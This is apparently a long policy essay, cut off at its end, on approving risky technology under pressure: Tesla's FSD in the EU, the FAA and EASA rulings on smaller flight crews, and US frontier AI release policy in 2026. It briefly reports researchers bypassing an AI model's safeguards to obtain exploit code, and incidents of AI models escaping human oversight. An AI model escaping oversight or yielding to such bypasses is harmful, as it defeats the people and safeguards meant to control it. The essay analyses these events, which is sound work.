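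When Tesla appealed to its owners in November 2025, RDW had already agreed a schedule under which the company would demonstrate compliance in February 2026. RDW issued the approval on 10 April, after more than 18 months of examination, so the appeal did not bring the decision forward from the planned date.

The approval uses the Article 39 exemption for the parts of FSD that break Regulation 171. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant must show that its system is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. Ford already had an Article 39 approval for its driver-assistance system BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. FSD also allows this on ordinary streets.

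RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament on 16 June, gives more detail about the tests. The examination was substantial, and RDW did much of the testing itself. It made over 1,000 test runs and spent more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of driving with FSD in Europe and compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it. Its data specialists reviewed Tesla's statistics as well.

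In April, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it called FSD "at least as safe" as the others, and it did not explain this slight change. The June wording matches the legal test in Article 39 and is easier to defend. In April, RDW had claimed more than the article requires. RDW did not say in either month that a car with FSD is safer than the same car without it. If other assistance systems prevent few crashes, as the IIHS research suggests, FSD could be as safe as they are without making the car any safer.

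RDW also required Tesla to report every month after approval, instead of every year. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with FSD "without any relevant incidents". By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such incidents is below about one per 8 million kilometers.

The absence of relevant incidents over 24 million kilometers is very weak evidence about deaths. Even at the American rate of about one fatal crash per 105 million kilometers, there would be about an 80% chance of driving that far without one, and Tesla acknowledges on its dashboard that European roads are safer. RDW also did not define a relevant incident. At the collision rate that Tesla later published, two or three collisions would be expected over this distance. Their absence from the record may have been luck, or RDW may have excluded collisions for which it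 did not blame the system.

The distance also came from many cars that had each driven only about 600 kilometers with FSD. Most of their drivers were still new to it, so the record covers the period when people are most likely to watch carefully.

### Tesla's figure of 4.1

On 1 September Tesla announced that, in the five European countries that then allowed FSD, cars using it had 4.1 times fewer collisions per kilometer than manually driven Teslas. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives the number of collisions, and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, gives the distances. The ratios in the last column are calculated from these collision counts and distances.

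| Road | Distance with FSD (million km) | Collisions with FSD | Distance driven manually (million km) | Collisions in manual driving | Manual rate divided by FSD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 65.5 | 3 | 578.1 | 137 | 5.2 |
| Other roads | 36.6 | 9 | 717.6 | 490 | 2.8 |
| All | 102.1 | 12 | 1,295.7 | 627 | 4.1 |

This is a much better comparison than the one Tesla had used in its American marketing, which compared crashes that set off airbags in its own cars with a national figure that included milder crashes. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) to NHTSA pointed out that federal data had a separate category for airbag crashes. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older. It had told Swedish regulators that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives, a figure that assumes every vehicle in the United States, including trucks and motorcycles,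 becomes a Tesla using FSD.

The European figure still overstates FSD's advantage, because motorways are safer per kilometer than other roads and FSD did 64% of its driving on them, against 45% for manual driving. If both groups had used the same mix of roads, the ratio would fall to between 3.1 and 3.4, depending on which group's mix is used. With only 12 collisions, the 95% confidence interval for an adjusted ratio of 3.4 is also wide, from about 1.9 to 6.5. Even a ratio of 1.9 would be a large benefit if the two groups were otherwise alike.

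Collision rates with FSD on and off may not be comparable. Drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the situation was. Suppose a fifth of manual driving takes place in conditions ten times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers never use FSD in those conditions. Manual driving would then have 2.8 times as many collisions per kilometer as FSD driving (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10), even if FSD had no effect on safety. Real drivers are unlikely to be so selective, but weaker selection could account for part of the difference between the two rates.

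In its collision studies, Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, so a driver who takes over at the last moment does not improve FSD's record. But if a driver turns the system off ten seconds before a difficult junction, the risk at that junction is still counted under manual driving.

The two groups may also differ in their cars and owners. FSD in Europe runs only on cars with Tesla's newest computer, while the manual group appears to include cars with older computers. Tesla made a fairer comparison in its American study of lane changes, which included only cars that had the new computer and whose owners had enabled FSD. It could do the same for European collisions, or compare the same owners before and after they got the system.

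Tesla's definition of a collision may also leave out some crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the people most at risk. It counts a crash if a device such as an airbag goes off or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. If a 1,900-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2 km/h. Unless it set off one of these devices, such a crash might go uncounted in either group, so the figure of 4.1 is weak evidence about pedestrians and cyclists.

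Alvarez reports that Tesla's figure in July was 5.2, based on 65 million kilometers. If the safety of manual driving didn't change, FSD cars had about six collisions in the first 65 million kilometers and another six in the next 37 million. Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but with so few collisions it could easily be chance.

### From one approval to a dozen

Other countries can recognize a provisional Article 39 approval without repeating the tests. Lithuania and Estonia recognized the Dutch approval in May 2026, Denmark and Belgium followed in June, and about a dozen countries had done so by December. These recognitions show that governments trusted RDW or wanted the technology, but they add little evidence about safety because they all rest on the same examination.

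Some officials also seem to have relied on Tesla's American numbers. A Greek regulator cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" showing a very significant drop in accidents, although the ministry declined to tell Reuters whether the data came from Tesla. RDW warns that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. But Tesla says its dashboard, which relies heavily on North American driving, was a key part of the evidence for the Dutch approval.

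Nordic authorities were more skeptical. Tesla owners wrote to Norway's road authority that FSD could cut accidents by up to 90%, and Stein-Helge Mundal, an official there, replied that the figures were "self-produced" and hard to relate to official statistics. Sweden indicated it might oppose EU recognition because of how FSD handled speed limits, and Finland also raised concerns. In Denmark, the motoring association FDM said it had found a serious error in the system's behavior in its own assessment, but ETSC (2026) reports that the Danish authority approved FSD anyway.

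Tesla's published tests did little to address northern winters. The northernmost of its six test cities was Copenhagen, and the tests ended in November. Tesla's test cars had also driven about 64,000 kilometers with FSD in Finland. Its manual warns that rain, snow, fog and direct sun can significantly degrade performance.

FSD originally let drivers set a maximum speed up to 50% above the limit. To defend speeding, Tesla examined 680 cases in which its test cars exceeded the limit near other traffic, and found that they were at or below the median speed of surrounding vehicles in 98% of them. This shows that FSD kept pace with other drivers, many of whom were also speeding, but not that its speed was safe for a person crossing the road. At 50% above the limit, such as 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, a car has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it has at the limit.

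Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that Tesla cut this margin to 10% and tightened its driver monitoring after pressure from France, Germany and other countries. Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because critics thought "Full Self-Driving" misled drivers about what it could do. Jakobi adds in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the speed margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, and that drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

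These changes came months after RDW had judged the system safe enough for Dutch roads. The larger countries could insist on them because Tesla needed their votes. EU approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, and the first five countries to allow FSD had only about 9% of that population. Tesla therefore had a commercial reason to make the system drive more cautiously.

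It also slowed the process. The Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, made up of member states, decides on the exemption. It discussed FSD in May and June without voting. Tesla then hoped for a vote on 6 October, but none took place. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the committee had moved its next meeting from 1 December to 15 December. The European Commission was preparing a draft decision for that meeting, but Jakobi cites a letter in which the Commission said everyone involved still thought technical changes were necessary.

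Meanwhile, support has grown. EVwire reported in September that Sweden had signaled it would vote yes. France said in July that it opposed the system in its existing form, and in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December, it announced that it would vote yes. It asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and a quick response to drivers' feedback.

### Approve now or wait for more evidence

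The case for approval starts with the 19,400 people who died on EU roads in 2025. If FSD prevents crashes, more people will die while approval is delayed. RAND's researchers made the same argument for releasing self-driving cars early. Supporters can also point to RDW's long examination, the monthly reports, and Tesla's ability to correct a fault by software update. The early European data have weaknesses, but they show no sign that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving.

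But few lives are at stake in the short term. In September about 70,000 European owners were using FSD and together drove about a million kilometers a day. At the American rate, manual drivers driving that distance every day for a year would have three or four fatal crashes. If FSD prevented two-thirds of them, withholding it from these owners for a year would result in about two more fatal crashes. EU-wide approval would raise the number of crashes prevented, but only as fast as people bought and used the system.

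ETSC does not oppose the technology in principle, but it wants independent evidence that FSD improves safety without creating new risks, and evidence that drivers stay attentive "over months of ordinary use, not on a test track". It also asks who will investigate when something goes wrong, since Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. The question came up again at a meeting on 1 July, when a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyze the monitoring data for other countries that adopted its approval. RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there.

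Nobody can collect evidence from months of ordinary use without letting ordinary people use the system. A limited release is a sensible way to do this, much as Category II landings produced evidence for Category III. Showing with 95% confidence that the system's fatal crash rate is below the American average would take 315 million kilometers without a death. At a million kilometers a day, the European fleet would cover that distance in under a year. Showing that the rate is below Europe's lower average would take longer. ETSC's request for evidence before wider approval is therefore realistic, as long as some countries have already accepted the risk of producing it.

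The evidence would also have to be public. RDW declined to publish the safety data behind its approval, saying they were commercially sensitive, and the committee of member states meets in private. When the FAA wrote special conditions for the A320, outsiders could read the proposals, object to them and see the agency's answers. Tesla's dashboard went online almost five months after the Dutch decision, and the company chose what to include.

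Outsiders cannot easily tell whether demand influenced RDW. The length of the examination and the missed February date suggest that it did not simply rush. Its acceptance of a 50% speeding margin is more troubling, because other governments thought the margin unsafe and Tesla later managed without it. But RDW may have considered the driver responsible for choosing the speed, which would be consistent with driver assistance and could explain the decision without pressure from demand.

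The December vote will affect more than Tesla. According to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, if the EU authorizes FSD, Article 40 of the same regulation requires the Commission to take immediate steps to adapt the rules, in this case by proposing changes to Regulation 171. An exemption for one company could therefore become the starting point for the standard every manufacturer has to meet.

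RDW said in 2025 that without a majority, its approval would stay valid in the Netherlands, but Claims Journal reports that a rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and all the national recognitions. According to Jakobi, they would lapse after six months. Governments would then have to withdraw a feature that tens of thousands of drivers use and many pay for every month. Each recognition since April has made withdrawing it more awkward, though none required a new test.

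## When regulators accepted and refused smaller flight crews

Airline pilots supervise each other as well as the aircraft, unlike a driver, who supervises a car alone. Manufacturers have nevertheless asked regulators to let automation replace a member of the flight crew. In 1980 the FAA approved a new version of the DC-9 without a flight engineer, and a presidential task force upheld the decision. In 2025 European regulators declined to let one pilot fly alone while the other slept.

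### How the flight engineer's job disappeared

Flight engineers began as mechanics who traveled with the aircraft. Pan American gave them their own station on its flying boats in 1935, and they later controlled engine power and monitored fuel. From 1948 American rules required an engineer on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced that limit with a list of workload factors and approved the first DC-9 for two pilots.

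Douglas had put every flight control on the DC-9 within reach of either pilot and simplified the other systems. The DC-9-80 added a digital flight guidance system that could control thrust throughout the flight, instead of only on the approach. The FAA counted ten changes from the previous model that reduced the pilots' workload, nine of which removed a task.

The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted three people in the cockpit. It argued that traffic was growing, that automated systems failed more often than manufacturers admitted, and that a third person could look for other aircraft and help if a pilot collapsed. It was also protecting jobs. According to *Flying the Line Vol. 2*, a history of the union, the leader of United's pilots knew that many junior colleagues would be laid off when the Boeing 737 replaced the larger 727. United flew its 737s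 with three pilots, but the third had nothing to do, and the union struggled to get management to give that pilot "meaningful duties".

Smaller crews saved airlines one crew member's pay on every flight, though a reliable total is hard to find. The World Socialist Web Site (2021) reports that ALPA accepted $75 million in cuts in July 1981, including two-pilot crews on 737s. The same deal raised pilots' monthly flying from 62 hours to at least 81, which may account for much of the $75 million.

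### The task force of 1981

ALPA had threatened to stop work on 2 March 1981. It called off the walkout after an agreement that led to the task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. President Reagan appointed three members on 5 March and gave them 120 days to say whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, which was already in production, and planned aircraft such as the Boeing 757 and 767. The chairman, John McLucas, had once run the FAA, so he was judging his former agency's work.

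McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf delivered the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981) a day early, after holding ten days of public hearings, riding in the cockpit on dozens of flights and analyzing 230 accidents on American passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They classed 74 of the accidents as crew-related, meaning investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

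| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The large difference in the first row came mostly from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which have little to do with crew size. The crew-related accident rates are more informative. For two-person crews, the rate was slightly lower per departure but about 65% higher per hour. Most accidents happen near airports, and the rates imply that flights with two-person crews averaged about 55 minutes, against nearly 110 for the others. The hourly rate therefore makes two-person crews look worse because they landed more often, and McLucas and colleagues were right to prefer the rate per departure.

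They concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". The second claim does not follow from the first. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With so few accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the two-person rate runs from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it.

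Some of the other evidence favored the union. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews appeared to stray from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near collisions in which they saw the other aircraft in time to avoid it, the third member had seen it first in 37% of cases, about as often as expected if all three were equally good lookouts. McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and crew size often had to be inferred.

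Douglas measured workload by listing the pilots' tasks and comparing the time they took with the time available. It conceded that this method ignores mental effort. Douglas and FAA pilots also flew the aircraft on simulated airline schedules and rated the workload afterward. These flights included equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. ALPA pointed to numerous errors in the flight logs and wanted airline pilots to fly harder scenarios in a simulator. The task force agreed that more simulation would help in future, but accepted the tests because no better method was ready.

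Its members unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots. They thought that the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310 could also be flown safely by two, subject to certification, and that a third crew member on any of them "would not be justified in the interest of safety".

Later accident records support the decision, though they can't show what a third person would have added. The 757 and, after some early crashes, Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners built good safety records with two-pilot crews. ALPA now calls two pilots the most important safety feature on an airliner, and its *Aviation's Safeguard* credits professional aviators with contributing to the safest period of commercial passenger flying. But collision warnings, ground warnings and training improved over the same years. The record rules out a disaster from removing the engineer much more firmly than it does a small loss of safety.

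### One pilot awake in cruise

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting. Under extended minimum-crew operations, there would be only two pilots, and one would rest during cruise while the other flew alone. A flight that now needs three pilots might then need two. Single-pilot operations would have only one pilot on board from takeoff to landing.

Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval of the cruise proposal and hoped flights could begin in 2027 or 2028, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus said new technology would let crews organize their cockpit time better and balance work with rest. Pilots' unions thought the real purpose was to save money and sell aircraft. The world's largest pilot organizations formed an alliance against the plan in March 2023, according to ALPA's *Multiplying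 Engagement* (2026). AviTrader reported that the proposal also caused conflict among airlines.

EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *eMCO-SiPO D-9 Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes how the researchers listed what a two-pilot crew does in ordinary flight and in emergencies, then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They used an A320 simulator to test fatigue, boredom and waking, and an A350 simulator to test how a lone pilot handled failures. The resting pilot stayed away from the controls for 150 minutes, including the time needed to wake up and hear a briefing.

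### What could go wrong

If the lone pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to fly itself safely until the other pilot took over. McLucas and colleagues found 59 cases of incapacitation on American airliners from 1971 to 1980. None led to a fatal accident, but the other pilot was normally awake and at the controls. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. They give no unit, but if this is the risk per flight hour, it is a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

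Any system that replaced the second pilot would also have to notice when the remaining pilot was incapacitated. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. The researchers found no sensor that matched a human colleague. If a flight attendant checked on the pilot every 15 minutes instead, a collapse would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average. Cargo flights may have no attendants.

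Fatigue is a much more common problem. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also fall asleep under the present rules. In a survey of 7,200 pilots, reported in The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026), 76% said they had had a microsleep on duty in the previous month. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group that opposes smaller crews, commissioned the survey, and tired pilots may have been more likely to respond.

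Suppose each pilot unintentionally sleeps for 1% of the cruise. If two pilots fall asleep independently, both will be asleep for 0.01% of it, so a lone pilot would leave the aircraft unwatched for 100 times as long. The real difference would be smaller, because two pilots on the same night flight tend to be tired at the same time. Longer rests might also leave pilots fresher, but the study could not show whether they would.

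Waking the other pilot does not immediately restore a two-pilot crew. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can impair thinking for up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the sleeper would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. In slower emergencies, the lone pilot would have to deal with the problem while briefing a groggy colleague. Pilots in the A350 experiment found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period, especially when the captain was the one waking up.

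The experimental evidence on how well pilots perform after waking was mixed. Crews in an A320 simulator handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as at other times, but few pilots took part, and the crew member who had been resting was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody corrected the error until the second pilot returned. Using the toilet would also be difficult, because healthy pilots take a break about every two hours and a lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for longer.

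EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with present cockpits and within the limits of the research, it "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" that having one pilot at the controls in cruise is as safe as having two. It did not conclude that flying alone in cruise is dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work.

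The evidence for fully single-pilot airliners is even weaker. NASA and the FAA compared crew configurations in a simulator study of present-day operations. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* reports that pilots who flew alone in the study dropped tasks, used checklists less and had an unacceptable workload. ALPA opposes single-pilot airliners, and a study of present-day operations is little evidence of how a pilot would perform in a cockpit designed for one person.

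### Why EASA could refuse

EASA had said that a smaller crew must be at least as safe as two pilots. The FAA's rule in 1980 required only a crew "sufficient for safe operation", and the agency believed it could accept or reject the manufacturer's design but not require a comparison with a three-person crew. The task force made its own comparison and treated the lack of a clear difference as a reason to approve. EASA's approach was to wait for proof, so the 1981 accident data would not have been enough, because they could not rule out a crew-related accident rate nearly 40% higher with the smaller crew.

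Regulators can therefore refuse a smaller crew much more easily when the rules require it to be as safe as the larger one and the applicant has to prove that it is. The same test can also block a change that would have turned out well, as removing the flight engineer did.

Both reviews published their evidence, so publication does not explain why their outcomes differed. Publication did let outsiders see which questions the manufacturers had left unanswered. In 1981 the manufacturers had briefed the task force extensively and shown it their cockpits.

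Organized opposition was strong in both cases, but pilots were divided in 1981. Delta's pilots had agreed in 1964 to fly the DC-9 with a crew of two, and after a year only two of the 75 flying it wanted a third crew member. The union at American Airlines took a middle position. By 1981 ALPA had no allies left in industry or government, according to *Flying the Line Vol. 2*. Opponents of solo cruise flying have been more united, and the International Transport Workers' Federation has brought cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers into the campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*.

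It is harder to show that this opposition changed EASA's decision. *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (AFM.aero, 2025) reports that the pause followed strong union opposition, but this establishes only the order of events. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030 in January 2025, five months before the final study appeared. In 1981, ALPA obtained a review by threatening a walkout, but the review did not produce the result it wanted.

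A safe existing practice was also available both times. Airlines could have kept flying with three people, and Boeing planned to certify the 767 for a three-person crew before seeking approval for two. But by 1981, two-pilot jets had made more than 19 million departures over 14 years. The DC-9-80 was a modest step from aircraft with a long record, the kind of change Downer considers fairly safe. Solo cruise flying in large airliners had no comparable record. European rules let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, but the proposal would have more than tripled the solo period.

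The law also made refusal easier for EASA than for the FAA. American law obliged the FAA to certify any design that met its minimum standards, which no longer required a flight engineer. European rules already required two pilots on jet airliners, so EASA could refuse by leaving the rules unchanged. Refusing the DC-9-80 would also have disrupted an aircraft already in production, whereas the A350 can keep flying with its present crew.

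The public also stood to lose little from the delay. Rutten and colleagues expected few savings from solo cruise flying, but they assumed limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. Airlines would save most if regulators relaxed those limits so two pilots could cover flights that now need three. Demand could therefore grow if the technology improves.

EASA has postponed the question of smaller crews. It now plans to develop a "Smart Cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor pilots' alertness, and to gather experience with it in ordinary two-pilot flights. ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025) warns that the pressure for smaller crews has not ended. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving toward specific requirements for different uses of AI.

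Introducing the equipment this way resembles the staged approval of automatic landing. It should show how often an alertness monitor misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm. It will provide much less evidence of how a pilot copes alone for two and a half hours at night, because a second pilot will be there to keep the first awake and correct mistakes.

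## How demand is shaping the release of advanced AI

EASA could refuse solo cruise flying by leaving its rules unchanged, but no US federal law requires approval before the release of a new AI model, so unless the rules change, developers can release one when they like. During 2026 the US government nevertheless sought early access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and used export controls to restrict two of them. By December a senator had introduced a bill that would require approval before release.

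### Who wants speed and who wants delay

Customers want new models to write software, do research and find security flaws. Demand can be very large. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes that model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Some customers also want early access for safety reasons. A model can help a hospital or bank find and fix software flaws before attackers have a similar tool, so a delay may do harm, as it did with collision warning.

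Developers worry about rivals, and their investors want a return on the cost of training. Suppose a company expects its new model to stay ahead of competitors for three months. A 30-day review would use up a third of that lead, and a 90-day review would use up all of it. A government that wants its own industry to stay ahead of foreign competitors has a similar reason to keep reviews short.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). They cited incidents over the summer in which AI models had escaped human oversight.

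Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the AI companies. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Competing chief executives can sincerely want this, because a company that slows down alone loses customers, while a limit on all companies leaves its position much the same. But they give up little by signing until someone proposes an actual limit, so the statement is weak evidence that they would accept a particular delay.

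Political demand has also changed direction more than once. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes how OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models. The federal government later opposed states' attempts to regulate them, and then more capable models renewed concern about risk.

### How long testing takes

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4 before its 2023 release. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That may be true, but automated tests help most with dangers that testers already know how to look for.

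According to Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's launch in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in the last month the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards by moving people from other teams. The effort was serious, but this also suggests that much of the work came late.

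What testers can do during a test matters more than how many weeks it lasts. Thirty people working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 4,800 hours, and so do 120 people working 40 hours each in one week. But the longer test gives the developer more chances to fix a fault and have testers attack the fixed version.

Neither schedule allows nearly as much testing as a model gets from its users after release. If a model has 200 million users and one in 10,000 spends an hour trying to get around its safeguards, those attempts total 20,000 hours. Testing before release therefore can't establish that nobody will find a way through, and Anthropic said at the launch that someone probably would.

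### From 90 days to 30

In May 2026 the White House drafted an executive order that would have given the government up to 90 days with the most capable models before their developers released them to other partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that some industry officials pushed for 14 days. On 21 May President Trump abandoned the signing. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as not wanting to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a revised order that set the limit at 30 days.

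The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar work. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".

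The 30 days of government access run before the release to partners, although Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* describes this as access before public release. If partners then had the model for two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it for 44 days before the public did. The government could also get no early access, since the scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing. Even so, the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

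Industry allies seem to have had a good deal of influence. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites an unnamed source who said David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, had secured the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had also pushed for the language against licensing. But Tech Policy Press found that the May draft already made the scheme voluntary and ruled out licensing. Those two terms were therefore not concessions made after the canceled signing, though Sacks and Baasch may have won them earlier or prevented others from removing them.

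Trump gave his reason for abandoning the first version, and the next version allowed a third as much time for a government check. This is fairly strong evidence that competitive pressure led to the shorter deadline. Neither version set a safety standard that a model had to pass, so the pressure did not lower one.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and long before the agencies' deadline for designing the new process. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. *Suspending Fable 5 access* reports that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

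On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt.

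That comparison is good evidence that the examples in the report added little to what attackers could already do, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have enabled. Officials could reasonably have wanted to know that before allowing the model back. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, nearly three weeks after the directive.

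By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need, and its monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying.

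The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. As with TCAS, most of its alarms are likely to be false if real threats are rare. Some pilots responded to false alarms by turning off the TCAS instructions. Fable 5's users can't turn off the classifier, but they can switch to a competitor, which gives Anthropic a reason to make it less sensitive over time.

The episode changed the release date and the scope of use. In practice it also raised the standard, because Fable 5 came back with a stricter safeguard than it had at launch. The government gained a larger role in testing models. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies expanded early access to future models that exceed the capabilities of existing ones in areas relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power to help test them.

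### A stop without a published standard

The Cato Institute, a libertarian policy institute, objected that nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous or "what would make them safe enough to release". It also pointed to OpenAI, which had reportedly delayed the rollout of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Cato opposes approval systems like the one for medicines, but it argued that an informal system could be worse, since officials in a formal one at least have to give reasons and allow appeals.

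Officials' public statements included no test that another developer could use to avoid the same order. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

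Anthropic largely agreed with Cato about the gap, writing that developers had no common way to judge how serious a bypass was and governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, based on four questions: how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A common scale would make decisions more predictable, but the companies writing it would also be subject to it.

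Cato went further, calling the voluntary system licensing in disguise and saying that companies that refused the tests would likely face retaliation. The Fable case supports only part of this, because Anthropic had let the government test the model's safeguards before release but had reportedly refused a request to wait.

Outsiders have little independent evidence on whether the government was too strict or too lenient. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to stay offline for so long. But the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says officials reportedly told CAISI, days after the June order,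 to stop publishing its evaluations.

### Europe's two timetables

The European Union had agreed on formal powers before these disputes. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

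The Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. Large European companies had already asked for a pause. The proposal would change the date and leave the duties mostly intact. Since the late standards and the lobbying both favored delay, we can't tell from the proposal how much the lobbying mattered.

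### Auditors by the end of the year

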